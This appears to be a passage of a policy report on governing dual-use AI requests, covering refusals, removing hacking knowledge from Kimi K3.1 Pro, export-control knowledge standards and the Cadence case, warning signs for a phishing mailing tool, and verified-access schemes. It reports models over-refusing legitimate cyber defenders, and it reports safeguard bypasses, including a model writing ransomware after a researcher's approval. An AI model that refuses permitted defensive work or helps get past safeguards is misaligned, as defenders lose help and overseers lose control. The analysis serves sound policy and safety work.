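| Make a substance in a laboratory, by a method the misuser already knows | 6 months | 6 months | Nothing |

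A refusal is most useful when the misuser would then have to adapt the flaw-finding tool without help. If they could never do that, *w* is effectively infinite and the refusal stops them. In the laboratory case, much work remains, but the model can't do it, so a refusal wouldn't slow the misuser down. Safeguards would have to be at the laboratory or its suppliers.

Because *w* accounts for the best alternative, it shrinks as open-weight models improve. If a downloadable model could adapt the flaw-finding tool in 30 hours, refusing would add only 10 hours to the misuser's work instead of 380. The policy writer must therefore repeat this test as often as the availability test.

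If a misuser can easily change a tool's target without help, refusing to change it does little to stop them. The policy writer then has to decide whether the tool itself is dangerous enough to restrict, or whether someone else can guard a later step.

### A drug-discovery tool turned towards poisons

A drug company showed how trivial this step can be in an exercise it published in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. Its researchers reversed that preference, and within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. The researchers, who had spent decades using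 computers to improve health, said they had never thought about the possibility of misuse before.

Changing the software's target took the company almost no work. If its researchers had asked a language model to make the change and it had refused, they could have made it themselves.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computer methods in cancer research, concludes only that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool and how many candidates the search then produces. The company made none of the molecules and nobody tested them, so the exercise did not show that any particular design would be poisonous.

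Some specialists thought the warning was overblown. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agrees that re-aiming such software is trivial and adds that people in the field have long been able to do it. But he thinks the hard work comes after a molecule is designed. It may be impossible to produce in quantity or useless as a weapon, and a state that wanted chemical weapons would have little reason to invent new ones. He expects new restrictions on the software to hinder honest research without making anyone safer.

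His argument is convincing about the designs, which are of little use by themselves. It is a weaker case against all new controls, because if production is the hard part, a check on production could work. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes three levels of misuser. Lay people have neither the knowledge nor the equipment. Small committed groups have some of both but may need a specialist company to make a new compound. States can recruit experts and work for years. A check at the specialist company would be most effective against small groups, since lay people are unlikely to get that far and states don't need to place an order. King's College London reports the researchers' view that few if any such checks existed.

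The researchers also recommended that developers offer such models through an online service and provide the code and data only on request. That would restrict who gets the tool, which makes sense when anyone who has it can give it a harmful target.

### Taking knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to make the targeting step harder by training a model that lacks the specialised knowledge for it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing the hacking material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

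The change was modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The new one gained 48 percentage points with the removal and would have gained 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

General engineering skill should survive this treatment. A model learns to program from vast amounts of ordinary code, including how computers use memory, how to read unfamiliar programs, how to diagnose crashes, and how to try again after a failed attempt. Writing an attack requires all of these abilities, plus a much smaller set of attack-specific facts and techniques. A developer can remove much of that set and leave the general skill its customers pay for. But a capable model can use that skill to rediscover some of what the developer removed, which may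 be why K3.1 Pro still did so well on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

The timing of the removal may matter too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot started from the same base model as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later training. If so, the removal limited what the later training added, but anything the base model had already learned about hacking probably remained. A developer that filtered the data from the beginning could remove more but would have to train a new base model.

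Removing knowledge should work better when the harm depends on facts that general skill can't replace, which makes biology and chemistry better candidates than hacking. A model can test an attack by running a program, but it can't work out the results of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. But someone who finds the missing text can still give it to the model, and an agent with a web browser may find it unaided. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* warns that states may be able to rebuild the data and the models.

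Unlike a safety classifier, this method still has an effect after someone downloads the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Someone who has the missing material and some skill can still train it back into the downloaded weights. Defenders also lose the same help as attackers. A hospital's security team that downloads K3.1 Pro gets a model that is worse at hacking, even if the team can prove who it is.

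Building an ordinary general-purpose tool often requires no specialized knowledge that could be removed from a model. The mailing program uses only techniques taught in beginners' programming courses, and a model that didn't know them would be useless for much legitimate work.

### Checks at suppliers and targets

A guard outside the model can work whether the misuser has a guarded model, an open-weight one or only a textbook. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Unlike the developer of a general design tool, the company sees the sequence that someone wants to make, and it can refuse the order.

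The check disappears if customers no longer need the supplier. One commenter on the 2021 synthesiser rule worried that automated benchtop machines could let unskilled people make DNA themselves. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines' software, but a misuser might alter it, so the commenter wanted export controls on the machines and, in some cases, their software. Home gunmaking has the same gap because no supplier sees what a person prints, which helps explain why legislators keep trying to regulate gun design files.

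The closest equivalent for software attacks is to fix flaws faster. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, the model built its attacks from fixes that users had not yet received. Delivering the fixes sooner would protect users from every attacker, including those whose models refuse nothing. Refusals also give defenders time to prepare, but that time helps only if they use it to repair their systems. Many can't do so quickly, particularly if they run old industrial equipment that no longer gets updates.

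| Guard | Effect on an open-weight model | Effect when someone repurposes a tool | Main cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the targeting request | Lasts until someone trains the refusals away | Helps only if the new user asks the model for that step | The model turns away people who test their own systems |
| Remove knowledge in training | Lasts until someone trains it back in | Helps only if re-aiming the tool needs that knowledge | Defenders lose the same help |
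| Check at the supplier or target | Works whatever the model does | Works if the harm has to pass through the checkpoint | Suppliers and customers bear delay and expense |

A model developer controls only refusals and training. It can help with outside checks, for instance by giving defenders early access to a new model, but it can't make a laboratory screen its orders or a hospital update its computers. If a policy relies on one of these checks, its writer should first find out whether the check exists.

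### Choosing the victims and the pretext

For the mailing program, the targeting step is choosing the victims and the pretext. Choosing victims takes almost no skill. A phishing crew can list company websites in a few minutes, and the recruiter needs the same kind of list. Refusing to help make that list would barely hinder the crew.

The pretext can take much more work. Suppose the crew could write one fake invoice in an hour by hand, or in five minutes with the model. A refusal would add 55 minutes of work. Now suppose the crew wants to send 500 people a message that refers to each person's job and current projects. At 20 minutes each, researching and writing the messages by hand would take about 167 hours. If the model could do it with three hours of supervision, a refusal would add about 164 hours, or less if the crew has an open-weight model that writes well enough.

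The model should decline to write the fake invoice, because the request reveals the fraud, but that refusal probably won't protect many people. Refusing to write deceptive messages tailored to individuals is likely to make more difference.

The policy also has to define when the program is "ready", as the bureau did for gun files. A user given an empty template still has to supply a pretext, but a user given a finished message posing as a bank's fraud department, with a blank for the customer's name, needs only a list of recipients. The same is true if the program looks up each person's recent purchases and works them into a fake delivery notice. In both cases the model would have done nearly all of the targeting, although the user has not named a victim. Blanks for a first name and an employer don't amount to targeting on their own, since almost every honest mailing uses them.

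None of these rules would stop the September fraud, because the recruiter's former colleague can write the fake invoice himself. Removing knowledge in training wouldn't help either, because an invoice is ordinary business writing. If his email provider doesn't notice the fraud, an accounts clerk can still stop the payment by phoning the real supplier before sending money to a new bank account.

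## Set what the model must notice about purpose

The model can't stop a phishing crew that asks only for a plain mailing program and writes its own pretext. But many people mention what a program is for, or upload a file that makes it obvious, and the policy has to specify which of these clues the model must act on. American law has a detailed rule of this kind for exporters of ordinary goods.

### What an exporter has to know

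An American company can sell most unlisted goods and software abroad without a licence, and it doesn't have to prove that its customers are honest. Catch-all controls require a licence when the company knows of a forbidden use or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies several, including *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. This rule requires a licence to send any item, even food or medicine, to Russia or Belarus if the company knows that the item is meant for a military use or user. For China and four other countries, the rule covers only a set list of items.

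A company can "know" something in this sense without being sure of it, because the legal definition includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog explains that this standard has been in the export rules since 1996 and is aimed at "willful blindness". American anti-bribery law has used it since 1988, mainly against companies that pay bribes through agents. In a 2004 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department proposed changing the export definition, but BIS still applies the old wording.

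The definition doesn't put a figure on "high", so exporters depend on official guidance. BIS tells them to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who turns down routine installation and training, or a shipment whose final destination is a freight company.

If there are no red flags, the exporter can rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to ask about the use, the user or the destination, and then reassess all the information. It can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, because an exporter that sells anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

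The guidance also forbids companies to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they plan to use a product. BIS would usually treat such a policy as making an offence worse. A company can be liable for what a single employee knows, so it needs a way for employees to report suspicious facts to someone who can stop the sale.

Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation extends export controls to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed to watch people covertly through their data and communications. An exporter needs authorisation for such an item once the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. Member states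 can also require authorisation when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. The American "high probability" standard falls somewhere between awareness and suspicion.

### The Cadence case

In July 2025 the American standard led to a large penalty over general-purpose software. Cadence Design Systems, a California company, makes tools for designing the chips in everything from phones to supercomputers. It agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break the export rules by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, which is under the country's Central Military Commission. The United States had put the university on its Entity List in February 2015 because it used American parts in supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear weapons research. After that, suppliers needed a licence to send it American products.

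Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university through an account in the name of Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* sets out what employees could see:

- The customer's address, 54 Beiya Road, didn't exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university's campus.
- Staff invited the customer's engineers to training abroad in letters that named the university as their employer and said it would pay.
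- Technicians installed equipment on the campus, which one of them called a "military based campus".
- A credit manager reported in 2020 that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to it.

Some employees also hid the connection. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's export control officer told staff about the listing the day it happened. A few months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the cover name in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees who sold to the account earned commission.

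In January 2019 Cadence asked the customer for a letter assuring it that no forbidden use or user was involved, and kept selling. Its American lawyers found the red flags in September 2020 and froze the account. Cadence then moved the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that one employee called "the same customer".

BIS counted 56 illegal exports through the account, worth about $45.3 million, while the Justice Department announced at least 59. After the two agencies credited part of each other's fines, Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports.

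The law firm Hughes Hubbard considers this the first significant corporate case to rest expressly on the full definition of knowledge. In *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025), the firm also notes that neither the letter of assurance nor later certificates from Phytium outweighed the red flags. A customer's assurance is enough by itself only when nothing looks suspicious.

The case was easy, however, because several employees plainly knew who the customer was, so it doesn't establish how many weaker clues add up to a "high probability". Selling to a listed organisation without a licence is also an offence even if the seller doesn't know who the buyer is. BIS charged Cadence on that basis over three other listed companies that had kept downloading its software through gaps in its systems.

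Cadence's sales staff, technicians and credit team each knew some of the facts, while the lawyers who could stop the sales knew little until 2020. Information can be scattered in the same way in an AI service. The model may have read an uploaded template made to look like a bank's, while the safety classifier receives only the user's latest message. A developer that kept the classifier's input narrow to reduce alerts would come close to self-blinding.

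### Letters that name a risk

The Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence, whether or not the company has noticed anything itself. Under the military-use rule, it can do this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military user or serve a military purpose. A senior official can give the notice orally, with written confirmation within two working days. A company that hasn't received a letter must still act on what it knows.

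Cadence received a letter about Central South CAD Center in November 2021, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*. Cadence had stopped selling to the customer more than a year earlier, so the letter came too late to prevent any of the sales.

BIS can also use letters to restrict trade with a whole country. On 23 May 2025 it told Cadence that chip-design software and technology in two categories needed a licence if anyone involved in the sale was in China. It cited an unacceptable risk of military use, according to the company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. BIS imposed similar restrictions on two competitors, Synopsys and Siemens, and withdrew all of these restrictions on 2 July. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for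 Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) connects the withdrawal to a deal in which China agreed to ease its own curbs on critical minerals.

The software was presumably just as useful to the Chinese military in July as in May, so we can infer little about the original risk from the withdrawal. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department also restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

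An AI developer could use the same method inside its own service. If its investigators find a fraud gang that always asks for the same unusual feature, they can add that feature to the warning signs the same day, without rewriting the general rule. The developer should record the evidence for each addition and let the addition expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise the model may keep refusing honest users long after the gang has changed its methods.

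### Which signs should count

Under the knowledge standard, a model helps with a general-purpose tool unless the conversation shows specified warning signs, and it doesn't question users who show none. But a policy writer can't simply copy BIS's official red flags, because some of them describe a large share of the people who ask a chatbot for code. The list includes customers who have little business background, who don't know how the product performs, or who are reluctant to discuss what they will use it for.

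A sign is useful if misusers show it much more often than honest people do. Among users who show it, the chance that a given one is a misuser is

misusers who show the sign ÷ everyone who shows the sign

In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 people who ask for the mailing program each month are preparing a phishing campaign, so the chance is 0.2% before the model has noticed anything. Some invented figures show how different signs would change it:

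| Sign | Honest users who show it (of 9,980) | Phishing crews who show it (of 20) | Chance that the user is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no purpose | 6,000 | 16 | 0.3% |
| Claims to be authorised | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Wants the wording varied to get past spam filters | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| Supplies a template that poses as a bank | 2 | 6 | 75% |

Most phishing crews and most honest people give no purpose, so the model can infer almost nothing from its absence. The request about spam filters is far more suspicious, yet 50 of the 54 people who make it are honest. Since only 7% are not, a refusal would be hard to justify, but a question would be reasonable. The template justifies a refusal, even though refusing would wrongly turn away two people, who might be testing their own company's staff.

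Weak signs can also add up. If a second sign were as rare as the request about spam filters and independent of it, about 76% of users who showed both would be phishing. But in practice signs often occur together. A marketing agency that worries about spam filters probably has several other habits that look odd, so multiplying the figures as if the signs were independent would exaggerate the danger.

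The right threshold also depends on how serious the harm would be. A 7% chance of misuse is too low to justify refusing help with a mailing program, but it could be more than enough to justify refusing help with a weapon.

### A rule for the mailing program

A policy could put the rule like this:

> When anyone asks for a program that collects published addresses and sends templated mail, write it without asking for a reason. If the conversation or a file shows a sign in the first group, decline the work. If the sign is in the second group, ask one question about it, and continue if the answer fits the rest of the conversation. Ignore signs in the third group. If a user reveals a fraud and then repeats the request without mentioning it, the sign still counts.

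The model should decline if the user says that the messages will trick people, or asks how to stop victims from tracing them. It should also decline if the template is made to look like it comes from a bank, a supplier or a colleague, or if the program is meant to collect passwords or card numbers from people who reply.

The model should ask about the purpose when the user wants the wording varied to get past spam filters, or wants the mail to appear to come from a different organisation's address. It should also ask when the stated purpose doesn't fit the material, such as a job advertisement that asks for bank details.

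When judging a user's purpose, the model should ignore words such as "scrape", "target", "blast" or "payload". It should also ignore a missing or vague purpose, a user's inexperience with programming, a long list of recipients, and a claim to be authorised.

Under this rule, the recruiter gets his program in March without being asked any questions. The rule also helps with the freelancer in the earlier example, who is unknowingly working for a fraudster. If the fraudster has given him a template made to look like a bank's, the model can explain what is wrong with it, and he may drop the job.

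The questions are the weakest part, because a user can lie as easily as Cadence's customer signed a letter of assurance. They mainly help honest people, who would otherwise get a refusal. The model can make lying slightly less useful by also changing the program, for example so that it sends only from the user's own domain and lets recipients unsubscribe. Few honest users would mind, though a crew with some programming skill could remove both features.

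An agent working alone may have nobody to ask. It could then finish the parts that raise no concern and report which step it left out and why. If it says nothing, the user may think the whole job is done.

### How models have treated defenders

The "ignore" group matters because models have often reacted to these signs. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least, at 6.6%.

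| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| No security vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Security vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| No stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| Stated authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Security vocabulary without stated authorisation | 28.7% |
| Security vocabulary with stated authorisation | 50.0% |

The models refused requests containing security vocabulary 2.72 times as often as requests without it, and refused even more often when the user said the work was authorised. Defenders got the least help with some of their most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with closing off a system's weak points and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

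The models seem to have refused requests that resembled an attacker's, rather than simply matching words from a list. Campbell and colleagues trained small programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program that used only the security terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. This resemblance is a poor guide for defenders' requests, because someone studying how malware survives a restart asks much the same questions as someone writing it.

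The study's figures are less precise than they look. It counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals, and it found them by searching for typical phrases. Judging by the percentages, only about one prompt in twenty contained security vocabulary, so the 50% figure is probably based on very few prompts. Those prompts may also have asked for riskier things than the others did.

Campbell and colleagues partly dealt with that last problem by rewording prompts to remove the claim of authorisation while keeping the task. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they reworded only prompts that a model had already refused, some of the drop could have come from asking a second time, since models' answers to the same prompt can vary. Still, refusals would probably have risen if the models had treated the claim as a reason to help.

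Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them up. The study included no attackers, so it can't show how much distrust is reasonable. But in the invented figures above, phishing crews claim authorisation twice as often as honest users, and the claim raises the chance of phishing only from 0.2% to 0.4%. That increase wouldn't justify nearly doubling the refusals.

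### Whether to believe what people say

Linder and colleagues leave stated purpose out of their framework because malicious users can hide their aims. Their two cloud-storage requests both asked the model to copy files whose names suggested passwords and then erase the record of activity. All three models refused the version that opened with a plainly malicious aim and carried out the version that didn't.

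Linder and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, since the actions were identical. Under the knowledge standard, though, the refusals were correct, because the user had announced a malicious purpose. The models' mistake was to carry out the other version without asking any questions. They gave too much weight to how the user introduced the task. The task itself was a red flag whatever the introduction said, because few honest administrators collect every password they can find and then wipe the logs.

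There is less evidence about later models. In a small test, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, a researcher gave four models the same 100 harmless rewriting tasks. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, completed the task. This last result suggests the problem is avoidable, though one model on one kind of task is weak evidence.

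The opposite error persists, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the browser attacks that had no stated malicious purpose. Nobody seems to have repeated the competition study on the leading models of late 2026, so a developer can't assume that newer models no longer treat defenders as suspect.

The case for ignoring stated purpose is that users can easily lie about it. If a model gives more help to people who call themselves security researchers, attackers will claim to be researchers too. A user who is refused after announcing a crime can also open a new conversation and leave the announcement out. A phishing crew that wanted the mailing program could do this in about a minute.

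A model that ignored a user's stated purpose would discard the clearest warnings it gets. If it wrote a mailing program for someone who had just described a plan to rob pensioners, it would be knowingly taking part in the plan, even if the same code would be harmless for another user.

The two arguments are about different kinds of statement. Honest people rarely claim to be planning a fraud, so an admission is strong evidence. Anyone can claim a good purpose, so that claim is weak evidence and shouldn't persuade the model to do work it would otherwise refuse. The claim can still shape the answer. The recruiter's explanation lets the model add a field for the job title, and it gives no reason to trust him less. Someone who needs more than the general rule allows would have to prove who they are, which they can't do in a conversation.

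The model does need to read admissions in context. A novelist may describe a fraud in the first person, and a manager may say "I want to phish my staff" when planning a training exercise. If the rest of the conversation fits an innocent reading, the model should ask about the user's purpose before it refuses. However, a finished message that poses as a bank would work just as well on real victims, even if it was written for a novel or a training exercise.

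A developer can test this with sets of requests for the same program that differ in only one detail. Adding the word "payload" or a claim of authorisation should not change the answer, but adding a stated plan to commit fraud should make the model refuse. If the tester then removes the stated plan but leaves in a template made to look like a bank's, the model should still refuse.

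## Let verified users past the line

Users can't prove their identity in a conversation, but a service can check it separately and relax some refusals for those who pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both set up such schemes in 2026. The schemes resemble License Exception ACE, which also depends partly on who the user is, except that the developer does the checking.

### The argument for checking the user

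Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts with the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to make a virus escape the immune system. A model that judges only the content has to treat both people alike, so it either wrongly refuses the researcher or wrongly helps the attacker. Existing systems try to infer the context from the conversation, but the user can invent that context. Wybitul wants evidence harder to fake, such as an identity document, membership of an institution or an official certificate.

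The proposed system would work like this:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge, according to how often each piece serves harmless and harmful purposes.
2. The developer decides what proof each category requires. In biology, basic knowledge might need none, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
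4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user has supplied the proof.
5. If the user hasn't, the system refuses and names the proof it needs. When the classifier is unsure, the system can instead let the model finish, keep a fuller log and review the answer before releasing it.

This is only a high-level proposal, and Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has tested the third step for this purpose. A separate classifier is the most practical option, but it may be weaker than the model it watches, a concern Ball and colleagues also raised. Wybitul's own suggestion, still entirely theoretical, is to train the model so that its virology knowledge sits in one module whose activity the system can detect. A user who kept the module from switching on would also lose access to that knowledge.

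Wybitul argues that access controls can't make things worse for people whom a model now wrongly refuses, because they can either accept the refusal or get verified. That is right for honest users, but safety depends on how well the checks keep out misusers. Suppose that 1,000 people a month ask for a working attack on a software flaw, and 50 of them are misusers. A blanket refusal helps nobody, while verification might let through 700 of the 950 honest people and two of the misusers. Most developers would probably accept that result for an ordinary flaw, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

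Preventing wrongful answers is more burdensome, because the system has to require proof for questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search of the topics in a million Claude conversations. Nearly all of that burden would fall on biologists. A similar rule for software would affect a far larger share of queries, because so many people use models to write programs.

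### What the cyber schemes check and unlock

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same argument about the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or an attack. OpenAI started Trusted Access as a pilot in February and later made it part of Daybreak, a wider security project. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI has added two access tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

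| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults with a paid plan | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware, on some models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised models |
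| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Identity or business registration, the work, account security | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of expertise, such as accreditation or certified staff | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |

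The account security rules are needed because someone who can't pass the checks might steal an approved user's account to misuse the tools. That makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones.

Many prohibitions still apply to verified users. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from testing systems without the owner's permission or passing their access on to customers. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious intent. A verified user's admission of malicious intent therefore still counts against them, as it should under the knowledge standard.

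Neither company can easily check that each test is authorised. Anthropic asks an in-house testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. This is a promise, like the letter of assurance in the Cadence case, but the organisation making it has given its legal name and could lose its access.

Project Glasswing, a separate Anthropic initiative, began in April 2026 with partners Anthropic chose instead of taking open applications. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview early to find flaws in important software. The roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that,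 for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members later moved into the Specialized Access tier.

### Restricted biology models

OpenAI offers approved organisations a family of biology models called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Research gives access to newer models for more advanced work. Companies and institutions apply under a business agreement, and laboratories at American universities have a separate route. OpenAI's *Request access* asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and the applicant's government ID. Approved users can't offer the models to outsiders.

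OpenAI also relaxes the restrictions on its ordinary models for vetted biology organisations. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, these organisations can use the less restricted models only for the research described in their application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is limited to approved users. When someone asks Fable for help with biological research and development, the service passes the request to a less capable model. Scientists in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, can use Mythos for this work, but its safeguards in other fields still apply.

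### The Validated End-User programme

The Validated End-User programme in American export law is a precedent for letting verified users past a restriction. The Commerce Department approves a named customer in advance, and suppliers can then send eligible items to the customer's approved facilities without a new licence each time. According to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, the programme can cover goods, software and technology, but not items that the government controls because of missiles or crime. The export regulations require officials to consider the customer's record of civilian business, and the customer must accept on-site reviews by American officials.

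The programme became important to South Korean chipmakers with factories in China. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK hynix a waiver. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS replaced the waiver with Validated End-User status in 2023, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting the supply of chips.

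Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took that status away from a Samsung company, an SK hynix company and a factory that SK hynix had bought from Intel. BIS called the programme a loophole and objected that no American-owned chip factory had the same privilege. Its objection was about fair competition, so a company could lose its status even if it had used the equipment carefully. BIS gave the companies 120 days to obtain ordinary licences and said it intended to grant licences for continued operation. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, which gives a rough idea of the work that advance approval had saved.

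AI developers can watch approved customers more closely than export officials can, because a developer can keep every request and answer, while an inspector sees a factory only on the day of the visit. But the developer sees only what passes through its service, and a customer can take a finished exploit elsewhere, much as a factory can sell a chip.

### How the schemes have gone wrong

Users have lost access without doing anything wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the order at 5:21 pm and had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. ICTbusiness'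 *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that blocking only foreign nationals would have required checking every user's nationality. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning, unlike the chipmakers, who had 120 days to prepare.

OpenAI itself caused a smaller disruption when it removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to approve them.

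Approved users can also get inconsistent answers. Both companies warn that their safeguards may still block permitted work. At OpenAI, the answer also depends on the model, because Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. An analyst could therefore get help with a piece of malware, then be refused after switching to the newer model. Daybreak is also off by default in OpenAI's programming tool, so a user who forgets to turn it on gets the ordinary refusals.

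Small and foreign defenders have more trouble getting access. A penetration tester who works alone can't apply for either company's offensive tier. For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts any one of several credentials from a testing firm, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with none of them needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and at least two certified testers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's legal environment creates a risk that someone could divert its access or force the applicant to hand it over, and even an honest company can't do much about that risk.

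Anthropic has tried to reach more of these defenders. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. But in June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most one for every thousand expected to need the tools.

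Checks can also be too loose. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting into Anthropic's programme within days of a refusal in April. Helton found that Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware, which the approval excluded. This is one researcher's experience with one model, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. But it shows that when a user is approved for some dangerous work, the model and its classifiers still have to block the rest. Helton compares the programme to the rules for banks, which have to keep watching high-risk customers after checking their identity. An AI developer has the same reason to monitor approved accounts closely.

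### Ordinary software doesn't reach the check

AI companies will not verify everyone who wants a data pipeline. Anthropic tells users that they don't need its verification programme for everyday secure development, and OpenAI's general models review and repair code without special approval. Verification therefore matters only after a request has been classed as sensitive, either under the policy or by a classifier.

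A request for the mailing program wouldn't normally trigger an identity check. A developer could add one, and Wybitul puts the cost at under $2 per user, so checking all 10,000 people who ask each month would cost less than $20,000. Losing honest users would be a bigger problem than the expense. If a tenth of the 9,980 honest users would rather do without the program than upload a passport, the check would turn away 998 of them to hinder 20 phishing crews. Those crews could still pass the check with a stolen identity, use an open-weight model that has no check, or build the program in an afternoon with free software.

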